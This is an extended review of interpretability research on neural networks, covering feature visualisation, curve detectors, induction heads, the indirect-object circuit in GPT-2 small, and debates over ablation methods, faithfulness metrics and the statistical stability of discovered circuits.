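An essay on the website Explainable Intelligent Systems objects to the common inference that networks are intelligible because feature visualisation produces intelligible images. In this method, a computer adjusts an image's pixels until a neuron's activation is high, and researchers adjust the procedure until the images make sense to them. The essay compares the researchers' adjustments to a psychologist trying one analysis after another until a result becomes statistically significant. Because researchers keep the versions of the method that give intelligible images, such images cannot test whether networks are intelligible. The procedure's constraints also remove fine patterns that excite the neurons, and nobody has conclusively shown that networks ignore these patterns in natural images.

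Researchers' own statements support this description of their practice. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) introduced new constraints because earlier versions had "produced less recognizable images". *Feature Visualization* also reported that random directions in activation space often gave images that seemed interpretable, though less often than single neurons did. An interpretable image is therefore weak evidence that a neuron is a special unit of the network.

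The objection is much weaker against the ten curve detectors. Cammarata labelled the photographs without seeing the activations, and the measured response to a drawn arc does not depend on how an optimised image looks. A clock detector would probably have responded weakly to a bare arc. The drawings also give causal evidence, because the experimenters changed the curve and observed the effect. The team did rely on optimised images to explain many of the apparently unrelated photographs, which they said contained faint curves that the labeller had missed. A reader who distrusts the method can reject this explanation, which leaves much of the remaining 45% of the neuron's output unexplained.

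The objection holds against the wider claim that neurons are typically intelligible. Olah and colleagues support that claim with thousands of hours spent studying neurons, but this is the kind of exploratory judgement the essay refers to. The curve detectors do not supply the missing evidence, because they are not a random sample of neurons. The team chose them partly because curves are easy to draw and the neurons are only a few layers from the input.

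One finding suggests that the researchers were not just confirming what they expected. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) notes that curve detectors were not very surprising, since neuroscientists had already found them in the visual cortex of animals. It also describes a less familiar family of neurons, which respond to fine detail on one side of an image patch and smooth texture on the other. These neurons initially confused Olah and colleagues, who came to think that they help detect the boundaries of objects against a blurred background. The researchers needed a new category to describe this pattern, as Du Fay did when he distinguished two kinds of electricity.

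### Neurons with several meanings

Feature visualisation also revealed neurons that fit no single description. In *Feature Visualization*, the images for neuron 4e:55 showed cats, foxes and cars. *Zoom In* describes it as responding to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, and finds no property these have in common. Neurons like this are called polysemantic, and they mean that a feature cannot always be equated with one neuron. They also make circuits hard to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings feeds into another with five, the link between them represents 25 connections that cannot be considered separately.

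Olah and colleagues dealt with this by defining features as directions, with single neurons as a special case. They suggested that polysemantic neurons form because of superposition, in which the network spreads a feature over several neurons to save space. They hoped someone would find a way to "unfold" a network into pure features, each responding to one thing, or to train networks without polysemantic neurons. But their glossary has an entry for "polysemantic feature", so neuron 4e:55 is still a feature in one of the essay's senses.

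Defining features as directions instead of neurons protected the first claim from an obvious counterexample, but it also made the claim harder to refute. If a neuron is unintelligible, researchers can always reply that the features lie along other directions. That reply is informative only if they can find those directions, and in 2017 *Feature Visualization* had conceded that "we have almost no clue how to select meaningful directions". In practice, the number of polysemantic neurons also limited the original circuit analysis in the network's later layers, according to *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025).

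In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) re-examined the curve family using sparse autoencoders and tested their latents on the same kind of drawn curves. Some latents closely matched the known neurons, and others responded to orientations in the gaps between them. Gorton also examined a neuron that responds to curves in two very different orientations. It split mainly into three latents, one for each orientation and one that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third was an error of the autoencoder and trained two more autoencoders with a stronger penalty on activity. As the penalty increased, the latent that responded to both orientations weakened and the other two grew stronger.

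Gorton calls the paper a very early report and presents examples rather than a systematic survey. The term "curve detector" still applied when the unit of study changed from neurons to latents, and the drawn curves provided a common test for both. But the family, originally ten neurons, is now a larger set of directions, and how cleanly they separate depends partly on a setting that the researcher chooses.

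### Do other networks learn the same features?

*Zoom In* presents its third claim, universality, most cautiously. Researchers could use one "periodic table of visual features" for every model if universality held in the strongest sense, but would have to start again with each new network if it were mostly false. Olah and colleagues called their evidence anecdotal. They had seen curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in four networks of different designs (AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50), and a couple of simple features in models trained on photographs of places instead of ImageNet.

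They also said that correlation between neurons in two networks is not enough to show that the networks share a feature, because a detector for fur and a detector for dog bodies would often fire together. Researchers would need to characterise a feature properly in many models and then show that the same pattern of weights connects it to other features in each. In an interview, *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah put the claim more strongly, saying that the same circuits form even when the architecture and the data differ, and that a network is "literally learning the same weights".

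Later work offers some indirect support for simple features. *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) examined a neuron in AlexNet that responds to concentric circles and removed connections while trying to preserve its responses to chosen images. Separate groups of weights handled arcs at different rotations, while arcs of different sizes at the same rotation shared a group. InceptionV1 builds circles from curves in a similar way, though the similarity is in the design, not the weights.

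ScienceBlog's *Shrunken AI Models Reveal How the Brain's Visual Neurons Actually Work* reports on compact networks that model individual neurons in the brain's visual system. Their early layers were nearly identical, with filters for edges, curves and colour contrasts. The networks diverged sharply between the third and fourth layers, and from there each was specific to the neuron it modelled. Some divergence was to be expected because the networks modelled different neurons, but it still counts against the strongest version of the universality claim, which covers different tasks as well as different models. The finding does not show whether networks with the same task also develop the same complex features.

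## Induction heads in language models

An induction head is an attention head that helps a language model continue text that has already appeared in the same passage. Nelson Elhage and colleagues described such heads in 2021, in two-layer transformers. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) proposed that they might account for most of large models' in-context learning, the ability to use information in the prompt. That proposal has held up less well than the term, which is still standard. Barez and colleagues use induction heads as a case study three times, under features, circuits and learning dynamics.

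### How two heads continue a repetition

Suppose a story mentions "Mrs Dursley" and later reaches "Mrs" again. If each word is one token, the sequence is A B ... A, and the model should predict B. Two heads in different layers do this together:

1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it and copies what it finds there. The position of B now holds a record that A came before it.
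2. In a later layer, the induction head compares the current token, A, with these records. It attends to the position with the matching record, which is that of B.
3. The induction head copies B. This raises B's logit, the score that the model turns into a probability for the next token.

The procedure works for any A and B, including pairs that never occurred in training. It needs two layers because attention depends on comparing the contents of two positions, and the position of B contains no information about A until an earlier head puts it there. The rule can also make predictions worse. Olsson and colleagues found that models with induction heads became worse at predicting "Potter" in a story's first "Mrs Potter" when "Mrs Dursley" had already appeared twice.

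In a comment published with the paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research reported testing this account in two-layer models. He replaced each head's attention with an idealised version and measured how much this reduced the damage caused by ablating the head. The idealised previous-token head avoided 99% of the damage. For the induction head, a simple version of the rule avoided about 65%, and adding matches on two preceding tokens avoided another 10%. The simple description therefore leaves out part of what real induction heads do.

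### Definitions by mechanism, behaviour and role

The account above suggests defining an induction head by its mechanism, as a head that uses the output of a previous-token head in this way. The 2021 work was less strict. Olsson and colleagues, many of whom had taken part in it, wrote that they had found "a cluster of behaviors and mechanisms that tended to occur together". Some authors also call the pair of heads an induction head. The survey *Large Language Model Safety* (2024) says that an induction head consists of two attention heads and then calls one of the two the induction head.

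Olsson and colleagues switched to a definition by behaviour, because they could not work out the mechanism from the weights of large models with MLP layers. A head qualifies if it shows two properties on a repeated sequence of random tokens:

- Prefix matching: the head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token.
- Copying: the head raises the logit of the token it attends to.

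Random tokens ensure that the head cannot rely on familiar phrases. In Feest's terms this is an operational definition.

A third usage identifies induction heads by their supposed role. Olsson and colleagues treated that role as a hypothesis, but *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) introduces induction heads as a type of head "assumed critical" for in-context learning because the two appear together.

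These definitions can pick out different heads. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence that GPT-2 also uses another mechanism, in which an earlier head finds the previous A and copies its position, and a later head attends to the next position. The later head passes the behavioural test without relying on a previous-token head. In small models without MLPs, however, the behavioural scores correlated well with measures calculated from the weights, so two fairly independent procedures picked out the same heads.

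### Computing the scores

A head's attention from any position is a set of weights that add up to 1, spread over that position and the earlier ones. The prefix-matching score is the average weight that falls where an induction head should attend. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, take s random tokens, repeat all but the last, and compute

score = [A(s+1, 2) + A(s+2, 3) + ... + A(2s−1, s)] / (s − 1)

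where A(p, q) is the weight from position p to position q. With three tokens, the sequence is K M P K M. If the head gives a weight of 0.9 from the second K to the first M, and 0.7 from the second M to P, its score is (0.9 + 0.7) / 2 = 0.8. A head that spreads its attention evenly scores (1/4 + 1/5) / 2 = 0.225. One that attends only from each repeated token to its earlier copy scores 0, even though it has found the repetition.

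A head is much less likely to score high by chance on longer sequences. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) puts the chance level at about 0.011 in its test, while the best heads in eight small open models scored between 0.869 and 0.978.

The copying score measures how much of the head's total increase in logits goes to the token it attends to. It runs from −1, when the head raises only other tokens, to 1, when it raises only the attended token.

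### The case for a larger role

Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers. Most were small, with one to six layers, and six were larger, with 13 million to 13 billion parameters. They measured in-context learning by how much the loss dropped between the 50th and 500th tokens of a text. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. A larger drop means the extra context improves the model's predictions more.

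In every standard model with more than one layer, the drop in loss from early to late in the text grew abruptly early in training, from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. A drop of 0.4 nats means the model gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability late in the text as it does early on. Prefix-matching scores rose in the same window, and the training loss showed a visible bump.

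The paper makes six arguments from these and other results and grades each one. The last column of the table shows the grade for the boldest claim, that induction heads perform most in-context learning in large models.

| Argument | Evidence | Grade for large models |
|---|---|---|
| Co-occurrence | Induction heads form when in-context learning improves | Medium, correlational |
| Changed architecture | When one layer can do the work of two, the improvement appears even in one-layer models | Weak, interventional |
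| Ablation | Removing induction heads removes almost all in-context learning in small models without MLPs | None |
| Abstract examples | Some induction heads also help with translation or pattern matching | Plausibility |
| Mechanism | The copying rule should help prediction, and could extend to similar tokens | None |
| Extrapolation | Small and large models look alike on the measurements | Analogy |

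Olsson and colleagues did not ablate heads in the six larger models, so almost all the causal evidence came from small ones. They also described a rival explanation for the co-occurrence. Training may reach a point at which layers learn to work together, and this could produce induction heads and other mechanisms at the same time.

Olsson et al. (2022) called their evidence preliminary and indirect, but later summaries sometimes dropped that qualification. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) credits them with showing that ablating induction heads "wipes out most in-context learning", without limiting the claim to small models.

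### Few-shot tasks depend more on other heads

In-context learning more often means few-shot learning, in which the prompt contains worked examples of a task and the model completes a new one. Olsson and colleagues knew of this usage but chose the loss measure because it was more general. Researchers therefore had to test separately whether induction heads also drive few-shot learning.

*Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) had by then identified another candidate, heads whose output influences which task a model performs. In the model GPT-J, some of these heads passed the prefix-matching test. Others attended similarly to the example answers on few-shot prompts but failed the test on random tokens.

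Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. To find function-vector heads, they averaged each head's output over prompts for a task, such as naming a country's capital. They then shuffled the answers in the examples, inserted the averaged output, and measured how much more probable the correct answer became. They took the top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function-vector score. The two groups did not overlap in seven models and overlapped by 5 to 15% in the rest. The scores were still related, since function-vector heads typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction.

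When Yin and Steinhardt removed heads by induction score alone, few-shot accuracy on 19 tasks fell more than when they removed random heads. When they spared the top function-vector heads, however, removing induction heads from models above a billion parameters did about as little damage as removing random ones. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still caused a large drop in accuracy. Large models can therefore perform few-shot tasks reasonably well without most of their purely inductive heads, but the experiment cannot show whether a head with high scores on both measures was acting as an induction head or a function-vector head.

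On the loss measure, by contrast, removing induction heads had the larger effect in models above 345 million parameters, though the gap narrowed as models grew. Much of the apparent conflict with the 2022 paper therefore came from using one name for two abilities. Model size also contributed, because in the 70-million-parameter model both kinds of head mattered about equally for few-shot accuracy.

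### Changing what the model learns to copy

Yin and Steinhardt also followed seven models through training. Induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads around step 16,000. They found that many function-vector heads had earlier scored highly for induction, but found no induction heads that had earlier scored highly as function-vector heads. They speculated that learning induction helps models develop the more complex function-vector mechanism.

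Şahin and colleagues tested the importance of copying by training two billion-parameter models on the same text. For one, they left out of the training signal every token that completed a pair already seen in the passage, since copying could have predicted it. These made up 31.7% of tokens. By the end of training, this model's accuracy at continuing repeated random sequences was 66% lower than the normal model's. Only one of its heads ever reached a prefix-matching score above 0.8, compared with 12 of 128 in the normal model. Excluding the same number of tokens at random had almost no effect on the ability to continue repeated sequences in the first 5,000 steps.

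The altered model still developed few-shot learning and function-vector heads. On 34 tasks whose answers the model cannot normally copy from the prompt, its accuracy averaged 19.5%, compared with 20.6% for the normal model. Some of these tasks have few possible answers, so the right one may appear among the examples by chance. When the team excluded such examples, the altered model did better than the normal one, at 22.1% against 15.1%. These results make it unlikely that few-shot learning needs the abrupt formation of many induction heads, though the altered model retained some prefix matching. The main comparison used only one seed per condition, and accuracy was low in both models.

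The same experiment changes the interpretation of the 2022 result. The normal model showed no sudden improvement on the loss measure for tokens that copying could not predict. Ordinary text repeats itself so often that the original measure mostly reflects copying, which is close to the definition of an induction head.

Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, tried the opposite intervention, adding repeated random sequences to the training text. Few-shot results did not improve consistently. Sabry and Belz say the method reliably increases induction activity, but it did so only at their two smaller model sizes. Among the heads selected at a billion parameters, 12 had positive induction scores in the model trained on natural text, compared with 6 in the model trained with added repetitions. The results at that size are therefore weak evidence about whether more induction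 would help.

Sabry and Belz also found that removing the top induction heads lowered the billion-parameter natural-text model's score on simple few-shot tasks by 19.5%, while removing random heads lowered it by 4.0%. Since they chose the induction heads by induction score alone, this result agrees with the first round of Yin and Steinhardt's ablations.

Induction heads matter a great deal for predicting repeated patterns. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), removing all of them from two small Qwen2.5 models reduced the prediction of synthetic token sequences to chance, while removing random heads had little effect. A single head may matter less. In *Reading Without a Reader*, removing the top induction head significantly affected copying in three models, but the effect was weak or non-significant in the GPT-2 family.

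### A stable test with a changing purpose

Throughout this dispute, researchers kept identifying induction heads by their attention to repeated random tokens. The test works even in models with an unusual design. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) describes transformers with a built-in copying component, which had 4 induction heads, compared with 13 to 15 in ordinary models, and were better at copying.

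Researchers identify induction heads by a behavioural test that does not involve few-shot learning, so Yin and Steinhardt could report that these heads matter less for few-shot learning than many had thought, without changing what the term meant. If the term had meant "the heads that drive in-context learning", the same ablations would have left it unclear whether the theory was wrong or the researchers had removed the wrong heads.

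Many later studies, however, check only prefix matching, not copying. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* defends this on the grounds that nearly all heads contribute something to copying, so the copying score separates induction heads less cleanly. But the shorter test admits heads that the original definition excluded. Olsson and colleagues had found a few heads in their larger models that matched prefixes but had negative copying scores. In Şahin and colleagues' altered model, 6 of the 10 heads with the highest prefix-matching scores suppressed the correct token, compared with 2 of 10 in the normal model.

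Cut-offs also vary. *Copy-Paste Language Models* counts heads that score above 0.3 as induction heads, whereas Yin and Steinhardt count the top 2%. Under that second rule, some heads would count as "induction heads" even in a one-layer model that cannot form any.

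## The circuit for indirect objects in GPT-2

Induction heads are also part of a larger circuit that researchers have since used to test many methods. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tried to explain how GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, completes a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct next word is "Mary". Mary is the indirect object, the person who receives something, so the task is called indirect object identification (IOI).

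The team filled 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects. They measured the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct name minus that of the subject's name, here "John". Over 100,000 prompts it averaged 3.56, which makes the correct name about 35 times as probable as the other. The correct name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time. A simple rule can produce the correct name: find the names, drop any name that occurs twice, and output the one that remains.

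### Working back from the answer

To find the heads that carry out this rule, Wang and colleagues started at the output and worked backwards. They introduced a form of patching called path patching, which changes what one head sends along chosen routes and leaves its other routes alone:

1. Run the model on an IOI prompt, then on the same sentence with three unrelated names, such as "When Anna and Paul went to the store, Kate gave a drink to". No name repeats here, so there is no correct answer.
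2. Pick a head. In the first run, replace what it sends directly to the logits with what it sent in the second run.
3. Measure how much the average logit difference changes, and repeat for every head.
4. Take the heads that mattered and look for earlier heads that feed them.

In the first round, three heads near the end of the model caused a large drop. They attended mostly to the correct name, and the team suspected that they copied whatever they attended to. The team tested this by calculating what each head would output if it attended to a single name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens in over 95% of cases, compared with under 20% for an average head. The team called these three heads "name mover heads".

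In the second round, the team looked for heads that influence where the name movers attend, and found four. When they patched these heads, the name movers attended more to "John". In the third round, they traced what the four heads depend on and found heads that detect the repeated name. The full circuit has 26 heads in seven classes.

| Class | What the heads do |
|---|---|
| Duplicate token heads | Attend from the second "John" to the first and signal the repetition |
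| Previous-token heads | Copy information about "John" to the token after its first occurrence |
| Induction heads | Use that record to signal the repetition by a second route |
| S-inhibition heads | Pass the signal on, which turns the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover heads | Attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output |
| Backup name mover heads | Take over the copying when researchers ablate the name movers |
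| Negative name mover heads | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |

The induction heads passed the usual test on repeated random tokens, but they have a different role in this circuit, where their output mainly carries the position of the first "John" to later heads. When the team patched in signals for a different position, the logit difference fell almost as much as when they patched the S-inhibition heads. Patching in different names at the same positions had little effect. The test on random tokens identified the heads correctly, but it could not have predicted this role.

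Wang and colleagues ablated all the name movers at once, expecting the behaviour to fail, but the logit difference fell by only 5% because backup heads took over. The team suggests that this comes from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of the network.

"Interpretability in the Wild" covers only attention heads. The model cannot do the task when all the MLPs after the first layer are ablated, so the circuit depends on them, but the paper does not determine what they contribute.

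### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for judging a circuit. Let M be the whole model, C the circuit, and F(C) the average logit difference when researchers ablate everything outside C. C − K is C without the heads in a set K.

- Faithfulness: |F(M) − F(C)| is small.
- Completeness: for every set K of heads in C, |F(C − K) − F(M − K)| is small.
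- Minimality: for every head v in C, there is some set K of other heads in C for which |F(C − K) − F(C − K − v)| is large.

The completeness criterion detects redundant routes that a circuit leaves out. Suppose a model has two routes to the answer and either one is enough. A circuit containing only one of them is faithful. But if researchers remove that route from both the circuit and the model, the circuit fails while the model still works, which shows that the circuit was missing the other route. The set K in the minimality criterion also accounts for redundancy, since a backup head may look useless until the name movers are removed.

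The IOI circuit had a faithfulness gap of 0.46, which is 13% of the model's logit difference of 3.56, so it kept 87% of the model's performance. Every head passed the minimality test, though some contributed only about 1% of the original logit difference. The circuit did less well on completeness. There are too many sets K to test them all, so the team tested a sample. Random sets and whole classes of heads gave small gaps, but a search for the worst case found gaps of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the model's logit difference.

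"Interpretability in the Wild" also tested a reduced circuit without the backup and negative heads. Its faithfulness gap was only 0.1, so it matched the model more closely than the full circuit did. But removing random sets or whole classes of heads quickly showed that it was incomplete. Someone judging by faithfulness alone would have preferred the reduced circuit, even though it leaves out parts the model is known to use.

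The circuit also suggested a way to mislead the model. If the circuit works by detecting a repeated name, repeating "Mary" as well as "John" should cause errors. The model preferred the wrong name in 23.4% of such prompts, compared with 0.7% normally. With an extra "John" instead of an extra "Mary", the rate was 0.4%, so the added length did not explain the errors. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found these prompts without knowing the circuit.

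### One circuit, two scores

All these figures depend on what "ablate" means. Wang and colleagues used mean ablation, which replaces a head's output with its average over the three-name prompts. This removes the information about which name repeats but keeps whatever is constant across those prompts, such as the fact that a name should come next.

An invented model shows how much this can matter. Suppose its logit difference is a × b + c, where a, b and c are the outputs of heads A, B and C. On an IOI prompt a = 2, b = 1.5 and c = 0.5, so the logit difference is 3.5. Head A detects which name repeats. Head B indicates that a name is due and has the same output on every prompt. Head C adds a small push towards the correct name, and its output averages zero over the three-name prompts. Someone proposes that the circuit is head A alone.

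| Ablation of B and C | b | c | Logit difference | Share of 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.5 | 0 | 2 × 1.5 + 0 = 3 | 86% |
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 2 × 0 + 0 = 0 | 0% |

The circuit is nearly perfect on one measurement and useless on the other. Both measurements are valid, but only one includes predicting that a name comes next as part of the task.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found the same kind of dependence in the real IOI circuit. They compared seven earlier studies and found no two used the same ablation method. The studies differed, for example, in whether they removed whole heads or single connections, what they replaced the removed values with, and whether they treated each token position separately.

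Wang and colleagues described their circuit in terms of connections (edges) but tested it by ablating heads (nodes). When Miller and colleagues instead ablated edges at the token positions the circuit specifies, the median score rose well above 100%, meaning the circuit favoured the correct name more strongly than the full model did. They find this worrying because the edge test most closely matches the original claim. Replacing activations with those from a single three-name prompt, instead of an average, gave lower scores, although the difference was statistically significant only for nodes. Ablating at every token position also lowered the scores, and the order of the two names in the first clause affected them too.

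The percentage of the model's logit difference that the circuit recovers also depends on whether one averages before or after dividing. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Averaging the logit differences before dividing, as Wang and colleagues did, gives 2.5 / 2.5 = 100%. Computing a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gives (75% + 200%) / 2 = 137.5%.

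On individual prompts, some scores reached tens of thousands of percent. Miller and colleagues concluded that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many of them. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) attributes the extreme scores to small divisors rather than large errors. In the example above, the circuit is off by 1 on both prompts, but the second error looks much worse because the divisor is smaller. Wu and colleagues found this pattern in GPT-2 small and another small model, Pythia-160M, on IOI and two other tasks. The worst relative scores came from prompts on which the full model barely responded, and the absolute gap between circuit and model tended to be smaller on those prompts. Small divisors account for the outliers, but it is less clear that they account for the wide spread among ordinary prompts, which Miller and colleagues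 also reported.

The choice of ablation can change which connections belong to a circuit, as well as the circuit's score. Miller and colleagues examined an example in a small transformer whose workings are known, because a tool called Tracr compiled its weights from a written program. At each position in a text, the program reports what share of the characters so far are x's. One connection in the transformer supplies only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. Swapping in the connection's value from another input therefore changes nothing, and a researcher using this method would leave the connection out of the circuit. A researcher who set the value to zero would include it, because that destroys the position information.

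Earlier researchers had treated the zero-ablation circuit as the correct answer and found that three automatic search methods, all based on swapping, did not fully recover it. Miller and colleagues tested versions of the same methods against the swapping circuit, and all three recovered it perfectly. They conclude, "The task cannot be separated from the ablation methodology."

### Null hypotheses for six circuits

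A score of 87% does not show whether a circuit is good enough. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, replaced the score with statistical tests. Each of their three strict tests has a null hypothesis that describes an ideal circuit:

- Equivalence: on a random prompt, the circuit is about as likely to outscore the model as the model is to outscore the circuit. The probability must lie within 0.1 of one half.
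- Independence: after researchers remove the circuit, the score of what remains is statistically independent of the full model's score.
- Minimality: removing any edge of the circuit changes its score more than removing an irrelevant edge would, at least 90% of the time. To get irrelevant edges for comparison, the team added random paths to the circuit and removed edges from those.

A circuit passes if the data do not reject the null hypothesis. The team tested six circuits. Two were compiled with Tracr, and the other four were an induction circuit, the IOI circuit, a GPT-2 circuit that completes "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year, and a circuit that predicts variable names in the documentation of Python code.

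| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both Tracr circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Later year | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The two circuits from GPT-2 small failed all the stricter tests, while the induction and documentation circuits from toy models did somewhat better. In more lenient tests, the IOI circuit was significantly more faithful than random circuits, even when those contained 90% of the model's edges. Shi and colleagues conclude that the published circuits fall short of the ideal but are "far from being random subnetworks".

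The equivalence test counts how often the circuit outscores the model and ignores the size of the difference. A circuit would therefore fail if it scored 0.01 below the model on every prompt, but pass if it scored far too high on half the prompts and far too low on the other half. Passing any of the strict tests is also weaker evidence than failing one, because a circuit will pass if there is too little data. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often a circuit with a real defect passes their equivalence and independence tests.

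"Minimal" has different meanings in two tests of the IOI circuit. Wang and colleagues tested heads and found the circuit minimal, counting a head as necessary if it mattered after they had removed others. Shi and colleagues tested edges one at a time, with the rest of the circuit intact, and could remove about 20% of them with little effect on faithfulness, so by their test the circuit was not minimal. Both results can be correct, because a backup head's edges are redundant while the name movers work.

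### Different prompts, different circuits

Wang and colleagues built their circuit by hand. Most later studies use software that gives every edge an importance score and keeps the highest-scoring edges. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, point out that the resulting circuit is a statistical estimate and should come with a measure of uncertainty. Researchers want to know an edge's average causal effect over all prompts of the relevant kind and their altered versions, but they compute it from a sample. They then apply a selection rule to turn the averages into a circuit, so small errors in the averages can change whether an edge is included.

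An edge's effect varies a good deal from prompt to prompt. When Méloux and colleagues computed these effects exactly in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation was often about half the mean. With a common fast approximation, it often exceeded the mean.

They then changed the prompts and compared the resulting circuits by Jaccard index, which is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number of edges that appear in either. If two circuits have 100 edges each and share 72, the index is 72 / 128, or about 0.56. They used GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, a newer and larger model.

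| Change to the prompts | Average Jaccard index |
|---|---|
| Redraw the sample from the same prompts, with repeats | 0.561 |
| Generate a new dataset of the same kind | 0.790 |
| Paraphrase the prompts | 0.799 |

The circuits changed when Méloux and colleagues paraphrased the prompts, but less than when they redrew the sample. The comparison is slightly uneven because they did not paraphrase the prompts for subject-verb agreement, one of their three tasks. Still, the results suggest that much of the instability is sampling noise rather than sensitivity to wording. The researchers distinguish this noise from the deeper problem that several circuits may fit a behaviour equally well, however much data there is.

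Changing the software's settings could alter the circuit more. For IOI in the instruction-tuned Llama model, one variant of the scoring method gave a circuit with 9 edges, only one of which was also in the typical circuit of 6 edges (a Jaccard index of 0.071). However, these small circuits disagreed with the model on about 70% of prompts or more, so the low overlap between them is not very surprising.

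Wu and colleagues found a much stronger effect of wording when they identified a separate circuit for each prompt in GPT-2 small instead of averaging over prompts. For subject-verb agreement, the templates fell into two groups. Circuits within a group overlapped substantially, while circuits from different groups shared almost no edges. The circuits for IOI prompts also differed between templates. Averaging over mixed templates hides these differences because it blends several circuits into one.

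In one case the team took a circuit that promotes plural verbs from one sentence and patched it in another, which made the model more likely to produce singular verbs. Wu and colleagues infer that a comprehensive circuit for a task may be unattainable, because people can phrase a task in endlessly many ways. This inference goes further than their evidence, which comes from small models and a limited set of templates. They also examined models trained to have few nonzero weights, hoping they would reuse one circuit across templates. Circuits for different templates did overlap more, but so did circuits for different tasks, so the overlap may only mean that the same parts were used for several tasks.

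### What a certificate guarantees

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, try to remove the instability instead of measuring it. Their method works with any software that finds circuits:

1. Delete each example from the dataset at random, with a fixed probability.
2. Find a circuit using the examples that are left.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times and count how often each component appears.
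4. Keep components that almost always appear, reject those that almost never do, and leave the rest undecided. Undecided components stay out of the circuit.

For indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 small, the team started with 100 prompts and, in each run, deleted each prompt with probability 0.95, which typically left about five. They kept an edge if it appeared in more than 90% of runs, with a correction for chance. The guarantee holds for any nine edits to the dataset, where an edit adds, removes or replaces a prompt.

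Nine edits can affect a run only if at least one of the edited prompts survives the deletion. The deletion removes all nine with probability 0.95⁹ ≈ 0.63, so the edits can change at most 37% of runs. An edge that appeared in over 90% of runs must therefore still appear in over 53%. The number is nine because a tenth edit would lower this bound to just below half.

Anani and colleagues state that a certified decision stays the same under such edits, but their proof guarantees only that the majority vote does. An edge that drops from 90% of runs to 60% keeps its majority but would be undecided in a new analysis with the same cut-off.

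The certified IOI circuit answered every test prompt correctly with 13% of the model's edges, while the same software without certification needed 30%. Anani and colleagues chose the best of several settings for each task, which may slightly exaggerate the advantage. They also certified circuits in three image networks, ResNet-50, ResNet-101 and ViT-B/16. With the default settings, the guarantee for images covers a single edit. In ResNet-101, circuits for individual ImageNet categories recognised their category in 95% of images, compared with 78% for the full network. Anani and colleagues count this as a success, but a circuit that outperforms its model is not faithful to it in the sense that Wang and colleagues intended.

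The certificate shows that the answer is stable, but not that it is correct. It holds for one way of scoring components and one method of ablation, and a consistently wrong method would also qualify for it. Nine edits are also too few to cover the change that concerned Wu and colleagues, since rewriting 100 prompts in a new template takes 100 edits.

### Meaning and measurement

"The circuit for indirect objects" has an operational definition that includes the data, the ablation method and the required level of performance. In full, the original claim is that 26 heads preserve 87% of GPT-2 small's average logit difference on 15 templates when every other head's output is replaced with its average over three-name prompts. If researchers change the templates, the ablation or the required performance, a different set of components may qualify.

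One can reply that measured quantities often depend on the conditions of measurement without being artefacts of the apparatus. Water boils at 100 °C only at a certain air pressure, so scientists state the pressure along with the boiling point. Miller and colleagues similarly advise using zero ablation to include the mechanism that leads the model to output a name, and mean ablation to leave it out. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) recommends trying several sets of altered prompts and reporting how the results vary. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average Jaccard index exceeds 0.8 over at least 100 redrawn samples.

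This reply works well for the choice of ablation. In the Tracr program, the two methods disagree about one connection, and it is clear what that connection does and why only one method counts it. The reply works less well for wording. Boiling point can be calculated from pressure using a known curve, but nobody can yet calculate from one template's circuit which edges another template will use. The reply does not apply at all to redrawn samples, where the answer changes even though the question and the method stay the same. This is ordinary measurement error, which larger samples should reduce.

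Wu and colleagues suggest reversing the definition, so that a task is any set of prompts that engages the same circuit. The boundaries between tasks would then depend on which circuits the model uses, rather than on a person's judgment that two sentences pose the same problem. But this would also make "each task has one circuit" true by definition, and researchers would still have to decide how much overlap makes two circuits the same. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that there is not yet a principled way to tell which templates share a circuit.

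## Features as directions found by sparse autoencoders

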